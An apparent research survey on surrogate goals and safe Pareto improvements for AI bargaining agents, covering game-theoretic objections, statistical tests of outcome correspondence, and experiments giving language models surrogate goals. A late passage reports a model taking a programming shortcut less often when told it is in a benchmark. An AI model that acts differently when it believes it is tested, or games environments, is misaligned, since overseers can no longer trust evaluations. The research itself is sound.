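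Once Alice expects Bob to refuse, she will go back to threatening the advertising campaign, and Bob will be no better off than before. If she doesn't expect the refusal, Bob gains at her expense, which isn't a Pareto improvement either.

The instructions in the experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues contain this conflict. Their standard prompt tells the model to work only for its user and adds, "If a threat does not harm the user, ignore it completely." One example it gives is an agent threatening to waste its own resources on useless actions. Their simplest implementation of a surrogate goal puts extra instructions before this prompt. These tell the model to treat the burning of $1,000 exactly as it would treat $1,000 spent on harming the user, and they state that the size of the user's actual loss doesn't matter and that these extra instructions take precedence.

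This simple prompt reproduced the default behavior much less closely than methods that hide the surrogate threat from the model when it decides. That is consistent with the worry about harmless threats but is weak evidence for it, because the squared error that Oesterheld and colleagues report does not show whether the models gave in too rarely or too often. The researchers also suggest that explaining surrogate goals could make a model answer in the style of a game theory text. Their comparison does not separate this framing effect from the effect of the threat being harmless.

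The models in these experiments may not have had a strong tendency to resist harmless threats without being told to. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to harmless threats as much as to real ones, and Oesterheld and colleagues added the instruction about harmless threats to prevent this. Newer models may not need this instruction.

An agent that really cares about the surrogate goal has no reason to treat the threat as harmless, but it may have a reason to get rid of the goal. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that an agent that cares about platinum spheres has something new to lose. It could protect the spheres with another surrogate goal, or delete its concern for them so that nobody can use it in a threat. Baumann suggests making the agent care about keeping its modified goals, but admits that it is unclear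 how to do this. Making the goals impossible to change could be a mistake if the agent later has good reasons to change them.

In a comment on Baumann's post, Yudkowsky suggests choosing an event that also happens naturally. If spheres appear only because someone wants to threaten the agent, deleting the concern for spheres solves the whole problem. But if they also appear for other reasons, an agent that dislikes them loses something if it stops preventing them.

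Baumann also considers agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the policy with the best overall results across every situation it might face, and follows it even when it would gain by departing from it. If Bob does best with an agent that takes surrogate threats seriously, an updateless agent working for Bob will do so without any change in its goals. It understands that the burned money is harmless, but also that refusing for this reason would bring back the advertising threats.

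### Caravans and bandits

Principals may also respond to conflict becoming less harmful. The game theorist Vojtěch Kovařík argues that SPIs need an assumption beyond the two standard ones. The assumption is that outside the situation the SPI covers, principals and representatives behave, at least for strategic purposes, as if SPIs did not exist. He imagines that principals have already sent out their representatives and can no longer influence them. A fairy then appears unexpectedly and offers the principals a contract that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. Nobody could have prepared for this contract by choosing tougher representatives. Real principals may know years in advance that they will use an SPI, so they could prepare in this way.

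In Kovařík's example, a caravan carries $10 worth of goods through a forest where bandits can ambush it and demand a share. If the caravan gives in to an armed ambush, it loses $2 worth of goods in the commotion and the two sides split the rest. If it resists, the goods are destroyed and both sides are injured. Under the proposed SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they were armed. The table lists the caravan's payoff first, and both payoffs are net of the $1 each side spends on food.

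| | Armed demand | Unarmed demand |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

In each row, both sides do better if the bandits come unarmed, so the replacement is safe if the caravan's policy stays the same. The bandits can also leave the caravan alone, for payoffs of 9 and 0, but Kovařík assumes that by default they attack and the caravan gives in.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions would not produce this SPI. In the full game, a policy of giving in even to unarmed bandits is only weakly dominated, so Kovařík has to assume separately that nobody uses the unarmed options by default. His objection doesn't depend on this detail, because it concerns what happens after both sides have accepted the SPI.

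Suppose the merchant who sends the caravan knows that the bandits will come unarmed. Telling the caravan to resist now earns the merchant 9 instead of 4. The bandits still prefer to come unarmed, because against a caravan that resists they get −1 unarmed and −2 armed. If the bandits always make a demand, the only equilibrium is for them to come unarmed and for the caravan to resist, which gives the bandits −1 instead of the 3 they would have had without the SPI. If the caravan resists with probability r, unarmed bandits expect 4 − 5r, so the SPI leaves them worse off only if r exceeds 20%.

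The merchant doesn't need to be sure that every bandit has accepted the SPI. Let e be the share of bandits who still come armed. A caravan that resists everyone earns

9(1 − e) − 2e,

and one that gives in to everyone earns

4(1 − e) + 3e.

Resisting is better whenever e is below one half. If 10% of bandits come armed, resisting earns 7.9 on average, compared with 3.9 for giving in. This caravan treats armed and unarmed bandits the same way, so a test comparing its responses to the two would show no difference. The bandits lose because the caravan's response to both has changed.

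### Aggression that nobody intends

A principal might deliberately make its representative tougher and erase the evidence. But Kovařík points out that the same change can happen without a plan. Principals may come to prefer aggressive bargainers because conflicts now do less damage, perhaps without noticing why their preferences have shifted. Representatives could also become tougher without any change in principals' preferences, if they vary at random and the successful ones spread.

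In his evolutionary version, many groups of bandits meet many caravans in random pairs. Each group or caravan follows a fixed strategy. After every round, the weight of a strategy in its population is multiplied by exp(U), where U is its average payoff against the other population. Coming unarmed earns the bandits 1 more than coming armed, whatever the caravans do, so the ratio of unarmed to armed bandits grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, each round.

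Suppose 1% of bandits start out unarmed and 1% of caravans start out resisting. At first, resistance nearly disappears, because most bandits are armed. After five rounds, 60% of the bandits are unarmed and resisting has become the better strategy. After twelve rounds, about 99% of the caravans resist, and the bandits' average payoff has fallen from about 3 to about −1. Something similar could happen to a company that keeps whichever negotiating agents bring in the most money. Once clashes are harmless, agents that refuse to back down will bring in more, and the company will keep them.

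If the bandits can get a payoff of 1 by becoming farmers, they will. This seems good only because they are bandits. Kovařík also considers rangers who keep the forest free of monsters and collect a share of the goods in return. If caravans stop paying, the rangers leave, and the caravans have to stop using the route. The merchants end up with 0 and the rangers with 1, whereas each would have had 3 without the SPI.

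The result depends on the wider setting. If the same parties meet repeatedly, the bandits can threaten to bring their weapons back, which may keep caravans giving in to unarmed demands. If the bandits can visibly commit in advance, they do best to refuse the SPI, because an armed demand forces the caravan to give in. The bandits then get 3, and both sides miss the chance of 4. Kovařík still expects SPIs to work in some settings and suggests that side payments, or a commitment to leave an agent's policy unchanged for some time, could help.

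### Lawyers, and the policy for real threats

In Oesterheld's reply, each side hires a lawyer as its representative and ties the lawyer's pay to the payoffs of the transformed game. A harmless clash then costs the lawyer as much as a real one would have. Even a lawyer who knows everything about SPIs therefore has no reason to bargain more aggressively, so representatives do not have to be ignorant of SPIs or pretend to be. An AI agent that really cares about its surrogate goal is in much the same position.

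This addresses the lawyers' incentives, but the clients still choose the lawyers. A client who knows that a clash will be harmless may hire a lawyer with a reputation for never giving way. To prevent this, the client would also have to choose the lawyer as if the clash were real.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the caravan's promise to treat unarmed demands like armed ones can mean two things. It could be a promise of equal treatment, which leaves the merchant free to choose the treatment later, so the merchant could keep the promise by telling the caravan to resist everyone. Or it could be a promise to keep the default policy, in which case the merchant would work out the right policy for a world where all demands are armed and follow it even when the bandits come unarmed. In that world the caravan should give in, because giving in yields 3 and resisting yields −2, so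 it also gives in to unarmed bandits and both sides get 4. Shah argued that the bandits should leave their weapons at home only in return for the second promise.

Kovařík agreed with this distinction and with Shah's advice to the bandits. They still disagreed about whether anyone can make such a promise. Kovařík said he understood how to commit to equal treatment but had no idea how to commit to the default policy. Once SPIs are in use, a world with only armed demands might have had a very different history, and it may not even be clear who "the merchant" would be in it. He accepted that the commitment is more realistic for advanced AI systems than for people and institutions. But such systems might also discover SPIs on their own, which would make it less valuable to work out the details for them now.

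Oesterheld and colleagues use a partial substitute for language models. They compare a model's response to surrogate threats with its response to default threats before they introduced the surrogate goal. They also check whether its response to default threats has changed since then. A model that began to refuse both kinds of threat would therefore fail, even though it treated them alike. But the comparison would not detect changes made before the baseline was recorded, such as the principal picking a tougher model because a surrogate goal was coming.

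### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take greater risks. Agents who expect an SPI to make conflict less harmful may start with higher demands, even though the SPI may leave any given set of demands unchanged. Other parties will foresee this and join only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. The Center's agenda gives two ways to make this condition more precise.

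- **Participation independence:** the agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not take part.

An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. In the agenda's example, the agent demands 60% of a contested resource whether or not the other side participates, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse to participate.

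For example, suppose the resource is worth 100, and the other side always accepts a demand for 50 but accepts a demand for 60 with probability 0.87. If it refuses, there is a conflict, which is worth −50 to the agent if it is real and 0 if an SPI makes it harmless. When conflict is real, demanding 60 yields about 46 on average, so the agent should demand 50. An SPI raises that average to about 52, so the agent should demand 60 instead. If the agent commits to 60 because it expects an SPI, and the other side then declines to take part, there is a 13% chance of a real conflict that demanding 50 would have avoided.

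Participation independence gives the other side a reason to join, because it will face the same demands if it refuses. That reason can hold even when the arrangement's existence has made the other side worse off, as in Kovařík's caravan example. A caravan that resists everyone satisfies participation independence, and the bandits have a reason to join because they prefer −1 to −2. But the caravan violates foreknowledge independence, since it would have given in if it had known that the bandits would be armed.

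The agenda describes the argument for foreknowledge independence as less clear, although some researchers consider the condition important. An agent that meets it does no extra harm when it encounters parties that refuse to use SPIs, because it makes the same demands of them as it would have made anyway. The Center on Long-Term Risk leaves open whether agents need this condition or only participation independence. Participation independence may be enough if the only goal is for agents to accept an SPI when offered one, but guaranteeing that nobody is worse off than in a world without SPIs seems to require something closer to foreknowledge independence.

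The difference also matters for work on programs that first compute what they would do by default and then look for an improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit such programs simultaneously. Neither player can react to the other's choice, so participation independence holds automatically. But a player who expects the other's program to make conflict less harmful could still submit a program with a more aggressive default.

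DiGiovanni and colleagues also address the worry that a player loses bargaining power by being willing to accept improvements. They assume that players are certain this willingness won't be punished. Under this assumption, if two programs fail to agree on an improvement, each responds to the other as it would have responded to the other's default program alone. They argue that it would be implausible to treat a program differently when it behaves no differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk is less sure, because agents may rely on rough indicators instead of reading each other's programs in detail. For instance, an agent that rejects SPIs might bargain harder against anyone known to use them.

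Foreknowledge independence may require principals to adopt surrogate goals before they make other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal has a reason to keep its demands moderate, because it would lose something if a surrogate threat were carried out. That reason is missing if someone with nothing at stake sets the demands first and adds the surrogate goal later. The agenda quotes Oesterheld's concern about a person who plans to hand over their resources to an AI in 20 years. If that person expects a surrogate goal to protect them eventually, and therefore makes many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train the AI, the arrangement has already changed their bargaining position.

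### Credibility and non-interference

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes Bob's agent cares about it, but she knows Bob would lose nothing if the agent refused. The agent's ordinary behavior may not convince her. In Baumann's example, an agent that often takes trouble to avoid death clearly wants to survive. But if it never spends anything on its surrogate goal, threateners will target its survival instead.

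Bob's agent could show that it cares about burned money by campaigning against artists who burn banknotes, but Oesterheld and colleagues want to avoid this kind of side effect. Alice might then believe that the agent has the surrogate goal, but Bob's resources would go to a campaign that does nothing for him. If observers learn about values mainly from actions, an agent cannot be fully credible without wasting some resources, though it can choose how much to waste.

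In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes a dormant surrogate goal that activates only when someone makes a threat. The agent would ignore banknotes burned in an art gallery and react only if someone burned them to put pressure on Bob. This prevents waste, but it also means Alice could not learn about the goal from the agent's everyday behavior. The agent must also recognize threats reliably, and Baumann expects that telling them apart from ordinary offers of trade will be difficult.

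Timing also affects credibility. An agent that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because people who know about the goal can use it in threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. Developers could also give an AI system the surrogate goal from the start, or make its goals transparent so that others don't have to infer them from its behavior.

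If the agent's goals were transparent, Alice could check that it cares about burned money, but not whether Bob would have chosen an equally stubborn agent if her threats had been real. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether a principal could avoid having to prove this by adopting a surrogate goal early and then delegating fully to the agent. Other parties would then need to verify only the change in the agent's goals, because an agent with something to lose would make all the later bargaining decisions. This check would not cover decisions the principal made before delegating.

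## How to test an agent for outcome correspondence

Once Bob has chosen an agent, anyone with access to it can compare how often it makes each choice in the original and transformed games. But no test can show which agent Bob would have chosen if SPIs did not exist.

### Matched prompts and a fixed mapping

The tester first writes the two games as matched prompts. For Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, one prompt describes the original game, including Player 2's option to concede, and the other describes the token game, with the actions called token 1 and token 2. Everything the SPI doesn't change, such as the persona, the answer format and the sampling settings, stays the same. The prompts should be as close as possible to the ones the agents will receive in practice, since small changes in layout can have large effects.

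Before running the test, the tester writes down which actions correspond. Here, daring corresponds to token 1 and swerving to token 2. Conceding has no counterpart, so every concession counts as a mismatch. If the tester chose the mapping afterwards, they could make an agent that dares 30% of the time and picks token 1 70% of the time appear to match perfectly by pairing daring with token 2.

Chicken has only one mapping that preserves the payoffs. Games with interchangeable options have several such mappings, and play needs to fit just one of them. In a pure coordination game, the tester can therefore count how often the players match, since that count is the same under every valid mapping.

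Oesterheld and colleagues built matched prompts for 101 threat scenarios, each with one background story and several alternative endings. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. Depending on the ending, it threatens to spread damaging rumors about him or to burn some of its own money, at the same cost to itself. The agent can only give in or refuse, so it is obvious which responses to the two threats correspond. The mapping may be less obvious when the agent has more options. For example, a business facing negative advertising could run positive advertising in reply, but this has no clear counterpart when the threat is to burn money.

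### Control prompts

An agent can choose differently on two prompts because of random sampling, because it reacts to any rewording, or because of the transformation itself. Extra prompts help separate these causes. The table shows a set of these prompts for Chicken.

| Prompt | What changes from the original game | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | No difference beyond sampling noise |
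| Paraphrase | Wording only | Little or no difference |
| Token game | Action names, payoff scale, no option to concede | Same rate of daring |
| Token game with a harmless clash | As above, but a clash pays each player 3.5 instead of −2 | More daring, which is now the dominant action |

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* why the paraphrase matters. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Without the paraphrase, the first result would have looked like a gender effect. They recommend a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the edit under study. An SPI may rewrite most of the prompt, so replacing a few words would be too weak a control.

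Some framing effects exceed this baseline. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models received conflicting instructions of equal authority. Changing how the conflict was presented shifted the distribution of answers by a total variation distance of 0.24 to 0.34, depending on the model, compared with 0.02 to 0.08 for paraphrases. The paraphrases changed only a connecting phrase, which may partly explain the low baseline. In *Framing Matters* (2026), a value-laden narration changed models' decisions 21 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, but a more vivid narration had no effect beyond the baseline.

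For an SPI, the principals should not subtract the paraphrase effect from the total. If Bob's agent gives in less often to surrogate threats, Alice will go back to threatening the advertising campaign, even if a paraphrase would have had the same effect. The paraphrase helps the principals decide what to repair. If it shifts the agent's choices as much as the transformation does, the agent is unstable in general, and rewriting the transformed game is unlikely to help. The default is then also unclear, because it depends on how the original game is worded. The tester can average over several paraphrases to get a fairer baseline.

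The harmless clash detects agents that ignore the payoffs. An agent that always picks the same letter would give matching answers on every other prompt in the table, but it wouldn't dare more often when daring becomes dominant. For threats, Oesterheld and colleagues use a pointless one, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. An agent that gives in to this as readily as to the other threats may treat surrogate and default threats alike only because it gives in to anything that sounds like a threat. They suspect that models do this because pointless threats are rare in the text they learn from. Someone who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread probably has a reason to think the target would mind.

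Some models had the opposite problem and never gave in to any threat in preliminary tests. Such a model trivially treats all threats alike, so Oesterheld and colleagues expanded their prompt until the responses varied. This suited their comparison of ways to implement surrogate goals, but someone testing a particular agent before using it should keep its real prompt, because the results might not hold under another one.

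### Estimating the squared difference

Suppose an agent gives in to a default threat with probability p and to the matching surrogate threat with probability q. The tester samples n responses to the default threat and m to the surrogate, and observes that the agent gives in at rates x and y. Using (x − y)² to estimate (p − q)² gives too high a value on average, because sampling noise makes x and y differ even when p and q are equal.

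1. For any random quantity, the average of its square equals the square of its average plus its variance. The average of x − y is p − q. The samples are independent, so the variance of x − y is p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m. On average, (x − y)² therefore exceeds (p − q)² by exactly this amount.
2. The tester does not know p, but can estimate its variance term from x. The average of x(1 − x) is p(1 − p)(n − 1)/n, so x(1 − x)/(n − 1) has the average p(1 − p)/n. The same holds for y.
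3. Subtracting both terms gives an unbiased estimate:

D = (x − y)² − x(1 − x)/(n − 1) − y(1 − y)/(m − 1).

Oesterheld and colleagues derive the same estimator in an appendix. They write the correction as the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean, divided by n(n − 1). For answers coded as 0 or 1, that sum equals n·x(1 − x), so the two formulas agree.

They sampled each scenario 20 times. If an agent gives in to the default threat 12 times out of 20 and to the surrogate threat 9 times out of 20, then

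D = 0.15² − 0.24/19 − 0.2475/19 ≈ −0.003.

Although a squared difference is never negative, its unbiased estimate is negative here because the 15-point gap is smaller than sampling noise alone would typically produce. With 20 samples per version and rates near one half, two sets of samples from the same agent typically differ by about 16 points.

Individual estimates are therefore of little use, but their average over many scenarios can be informative. The tester should keep negative estimates, because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back. If all rates are near one half, the average over 101 scenarios has a standard error of about 0.0035. An average squared difference of 0.001, or a typical shift of about 3 points, would be too small to distinguish from this noise, but a typical shift of 10 points would be clearly detectable.

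The tester should also report the average of y − x, because squaring removes the sign, which shows whether the agent became softer or tougher. In the Demand Game, the signed change in each agent's rate of demanding shows which country gains. If the average signed change is near zero but the squared difference is large, the agent has become softer in some scenarios and tougher in others. Oesterheld and colleagues report only the signed change for pointless threats, because giving in to them is always a mistake.

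Total variation distance has the same upward bias as (x − y)². With 20 samples per version and rates near one half, the measured distance between two sets of samples from the same agent averages about 0.13. Oesterheld and colleagues believe that no unbiased estimator exists for such absolute differences. The repeat prompt shows how much of a measured distance is due to noise.

### How many samples are enough

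The usual formula for comparing two rates appears in Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. The number of samples needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 0.45 and 0.55, n is 7.85 · 0.495/0.01, or about 390. The next table applies the formula to smaller shifts and to rates near 10%.

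| Shift to detect | Samples per version, rates near 50% | Samples per version, rates near 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 389 | 138 |
| 5 points | 1,566 | 562 |
| 2 points | 9,808 | 3,529 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many samples. Rates near 10% vary less from sample to sample, but cautious agents in the Demand Game also leave less room for error, so the tester may have to detect smaller shifts.

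These numbers apply to one pair of prompts, and even thousands of samples of that pair provide little evidence about other disputes, so the tester also needs many scenarios. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test for changes in a model's behavior after further training. Two of its three question sets contain 30 questions each, with six paraphrases of every question. Answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to be similar, so Kaplan counts each question, not each paraphrase, as an independent piece of evidence. The smallest shift these two sets could detect was about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the same kind of answer, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more.

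Kaplan also ran every test twice on each unchanged model. On one question set, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points, and the difference was statistically significant for 2 of 40 model versions, the number expected by chance. A similar check on the repeat prompt would show whether the tester's error estimates are realistic.

The tester must also decide what to do with refusals and unreadable answers. Oesterheld and colleagues resampled them and dropped any scenario that still had too few valid answers. When an agent is in real use, refusing has consequences of its own, so it is safer to count refusals as a separate outcome. Otherwise, an agent that answers every default threat but refuses to discuss half of the surrogate threats could pass the test.

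### Joint outcomes

Outcome correspondence concerns the combination of choices the representatives make. If they choose independently, the tester can calculate the frequency of each combination from how often each representative makes each choice. If they communicate first or play repeatedly, the tester has to run them together.

In that case, two agents can each keep their own rate and still produce worse outcomes. Suppose the players in Chicken can talk before choosing. In the original game, they always agree that one will dare and the other will swerve, and each is equally likely to be the one who dares, so each expects a payoff of 3. In the token game, they fail to agree, and each independently dares with probability 1/2. Each player still dares half the time, but now both dare in a quarter of the games, and each player's expected payoff falls to 2.5.

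Interaction can also change the size of a framing effect. Ye and colleagues changed the layout of the persona and measured the effect on cooperation. Compared with play against fixed strategies, the effect in self-play was 46 points larger for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 29 points larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 9 points smaller for DeepSeek V3.2. If Aliceland and Bobbesia use different models, they need to test that pairing in both roles.

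Such a test reveals who would probably have won the original game. A country that learns its agent usually wins may demand a better deal instead of accepting the SPI. To avoid this, the principals could have a third party run the test and report only whether the pair passed.

### Setting the pass mark

If an agent passes whenever its choices in the two games do not differ significantly, the test is easier to pass with fewer samples. Suppose an agent gives in to default threats 60% of the time and to surrogate threats 50% of the time. With 20 samples of each, it would pass about 90% of the time. With enough samples, an agent would fail because of a difference too small to matter.

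An equivalence test assumes that the difference between versions is too large unless the data show otherwise. The tester sets bounds on the acceptable difference in advance, and the agent passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between them. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives the required sample sizes. To show that the difference is smaller than 10 percentage points when the rates are near one half, the tester needs about 429 samples per version for 80% power, assuming the true difference is zero. For a bound of 5 percentage points, the tester needs about 1,713.

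The bounds should come from the payoffs. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a bound of 5 points because the differences it was studying were 30 to 48 points. The same bound would be too strict for some SPIs and too lax for others. If both agents in the Demand Game demand 30% of the time and each country loses 5 in a war, a one-sided rise of up to 54 points is tolerable. If a surrogate goal includes no margin for error, no drop is tolerable.

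If nothing else determines the bounds, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect. This may be reasonable in exploratory psychology, but here it would allow a tester with a small budget to approve a worse agent. The tester should also choose the bounds before seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a bound derived from the results only rules out larger effects and does not establish equivalence.

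For the Demand Game, the simplest approach is to compare the countries' true payoffs directly. Suppose the tester runs each version 400 times and gets these results.

| Outcome in the original game | Runs | Matching outcome in the transformed game | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (DM, DM) | 36 | (DL, DL) | 48 |
| (DM, RM) | 84 | (DL, RL) | 72 |
| (RM, DM) | 84 | (RL, DL) | 112 |
| (RM, RM) | 196 | (RL, RL) | 168 |

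Bob's agent demanded in 30% of the original games and 40% of the transformed ones. This difference is highly significant, so a conventional test would reject the agent. But Aliceland's average payoff rose from 0.46 to 0.90 and Bobbesia's from 0.46 to 1.10, and the lower 95% confidence limits for these gains are about 0.28 and 0.48. Both countries can therefore be fairly confident that they gain on average. A country that insists on the original guarantee of never losing in any individual case would still have to reject this pair.

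The bounds need not be symmetric. If Alice can threaten to burn $80 instead of spending $100 on advertising, and the agent gives in to the advertising threat 60% of the time, the $20 discount makes up for a drop of about 4.4 percentage points in that rate, so that is the lower bound. If the agent responds to both threats alike, a test needs about 1,500 samples of each threat to have 80% power to show that the drop is smaller than this. The upper bound depends on how much more often Bob can tolerate giving in, and on whether this would attract threats that Alice would not otherwise make.

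### What a pass does not establish

A test of this size can miss rare failures. If an agent makes no mistake in 400 runs, its error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. The benefit of an SPI is also hard to measure when conflict is rare. If both agents in the Demand Game demand 10% of the time, war occurs in 1% of games. Even if play in the two versions matched perfectly, the tester would need about 1,200 runs of each for an 80% chance of showing that the countries gain.

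The scenarios may also differ from those that matter in practice. Oesterheld and colleagues treat theirs as random draws from a wider population of threats, but a real threatener can choose the wording. If Alice finds a surrogate threat that the agent gives in to unusually often, she will use it repeatedly. Bob therefore needs to know how the agent behaves in the worst scenarios as well as on average, which means rerunning the most suspicious ones with many more samples.

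Longer interactions are harder to test because the two games may offer different responses along the way. A default threat could also draw in a third party whom the surrogate threat would not affect. For such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. This avoids matching every step but requires opponents who bargain about as well as the real ones.

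Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among closed models, the newest from each developer did best. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models act on this ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model commented on the testing so often.

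Early evidence suggests that at least one current model acts on such information. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this comparison covers a single environment.

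An agent's belief that it is being tested does the most harm to outcome correspondence when it affects the two games differently. A token game with numbered moves may look more like a test than a border dispute does, even when the stakes are real, and an agent that takes it for an exercise might play more boldly than it would have in the original game. The tester can check for this by adding the same line about a benchmark to both prompts and seeing whether the difference in play between the two games changes.

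Finally, a result applies only to the model and settings that the tester used. Kaplan notes that providers update models without changing their names. Settings can matter too. In one of Kaplan's experiments, a small Qwen model trained on mostly harmful medical advice gave the desired answers about self-interest almost as often as one trained on correct advice, as long as it could reason first. With reasoning off, it gave them 30 points less often. An agent that passes with reasoning on could likewise fail if its operator turns reasoning off to save money. The principals should specify the model version and settings in their agreement and repeat the test whenever either changes.

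## Prompting, fine-tuning and translation

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experiment that tried to give language-model agents a surrogate goal and measured how well it worked. They wanted each agent to give in to a threat to burn money exactly as often as it would to the matching default threat, and otherwise to behave as before. They compared four methods. One explains the surrogate goal in a prompt. Another fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on examples. The other two translate the threat to burn money into a default threat before the agent responds, using either an ordinary model or a fine-tuned one as the translator.

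The models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2023 and early 2024 and are several generations behind the leading models of late 2026. There seems to be no replication with newer models. The closest newer work is DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), a guide to testing whether models behave or reason in ways that would rule out SPIs. Such tests examine a model's judgment about SPIs, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues measured whether a model responds to two threats in the same way.

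### Scenarios and baseline

GPT-4 wrote the 101 threat scenarios, on topics ranging from online fraud to trade wars and military coups. Human reviewers then checked each scenario in two rounds, and most needed corrections. For a baseline, the researchers sampled each model's response to each default threat 20 times, both with and without written reasoning.

This baseline depends on the prompt as well as the models, because the researchers expanded the instructions to stop some models from refusing every threat and others from giving in to pointless ones. In the prompt's examples, an agent should ignore a protester who threatens to stop watering his houseplants, but pay a kidnapper who demands $50,000 for a child. The experiment shows how well each method preserves the behavior this prompt produces. The same models might have had a different baseline with ordinary instructions.

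To look for side effects, the researchers also had GPT-4 write scenarios in which banknotes might burn but nobody makes a threat. Of the 1,216 scenarios left after filtering, 950 involve a possible accidental fire and 266 involve somebody who plans to burn the money, often as performance art. The agent chooses between saving the money and doing something else. Saving it can be sensible, for example because the fire might spread, so the researchers measured only whether the surrogate goal changed the agent's choices.

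They also ran standard benchmarks with and without the surrogate goal. These included 570 questions from MMLU (which covers 57 subjects), 350 mathematics problems, 164 programming problems, and 654 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

### Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt

The simplest method is a prompt that tells the agent to treat burned money like money spent on harming its user. The prompt also explains the purpose of surrogate goals and tells the agent to ignore the surrogate goal in all other situations. About twenty labeled examples show what counts as a surrogate threat. For example, a person's threat to burn his savings unless he gets his way counts, but a report that mail containing $1,000 is on fire or a threat to spend his own money on ice cream does not.

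This is difficult for the model because it has to recognize the surrogate threat, imagine the matching default threat, work out how it would have responded to that, and then respond to the surrogate threat in the same way. If it would have given in to the default threat 25% of the time, it has to give in to the surrogate threat at the same rate, although the prompt doesn't state that rate.

Oesterheld and colleagues decided against including sample responses in the prompts, though they might have helped. To convey a 25% rate of giving in, a prompt might need four responses to the same threat, one that gives in and three that refuse. It is unclear whether models learn probabilities well from such examples, or what reasoning the examples should contain. Different models also have different default rates, so each would need its own set.

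### Fine-tuning on default responses

Fine-tuning can teach the model these rates without stating them. The version that worked best uses the model's own responses.

1. The researchers give the model a default threat, such as ScamCo's threat to spread rumors about a restaurant, and save its responses, including the reasoning.
2. They pair each saved response with the surrogate threat from the same scenario.
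3. They train the model on these pairs. They also train it on default threats paired with its usual responses, so that these do not change, and on pointless threats paired with refusals.

If the model gave in to 5 of the 20 default threats, 5 of the 20 training responses to the surrogate threat give in as well. The training data therefore contain the right rate of giving in for each scenario, apart from sampling noise. The responses are somewhat unnatural because they never mention surrogate goals and may discuss the damage from rumors when the threat is only to burn money.

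Another version used responses from GPT-4, the stronger model. GPT-4 gives in to threats at different rates from the original model, so the researchers had to discard some of its responses to match the original rates. Suppose the original model gives in to a threat 20% of the time, while GPT-4 gives in 12 times out of 20. Keeping all 8 of GPT-4's refusals and only 2 of the 12 responses that give in restores the 20% rate. If GPT-4 always gives in where the original model never does, no usable responses remain. A third version also used GPT-4, but had it respond to the surrogate threats with the explanatory prompt. GPT-4 does reason about surrogate goals in these responses, and the fine-tuned model is still given the explanatory prompt when it is used.

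The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's public service. They trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. They made only one pass through the training data because longer training led to overfitting. Training on bare answers without reasoning worked poorly. The service reported invalid results when the data paired one prompt with several different answers, and the researchers could not find out why. The fine-tuning results therefore apply only to agents that reason before they answer.

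### Detecting, translating and answering

The third method leaves the model unchanged and splits the task into three separate requests.

1. **Detection.** A model reads the situation and checks whether somebody is making a coercive threat, whether the threat is to burn banknotes, and whether the money belongs to the threatener.
2. **Translation.** If all three hold, a model rewrites the text so that the threatener makes a more ordinary threat at the same cost. It must leave everything else unchanged, including any signs that the threatener may be bluffing.
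3. **Answer.** A model receives the rewritten text with the usual instructions and decides whether to give in. If the first step detected nothing, it receives the original text.

In one of the researchers' examples for the translator, a bestselling author threatens a publisher to get it to spend more on promotion. The table shows the threat at each of the three steps.

| Step | What the model reads | What it produces |
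|---|---|---|
| Detection | The author will burn $500,000 unless the publisher adds $300,000 to the promotion budget | A surrogate threat is present |
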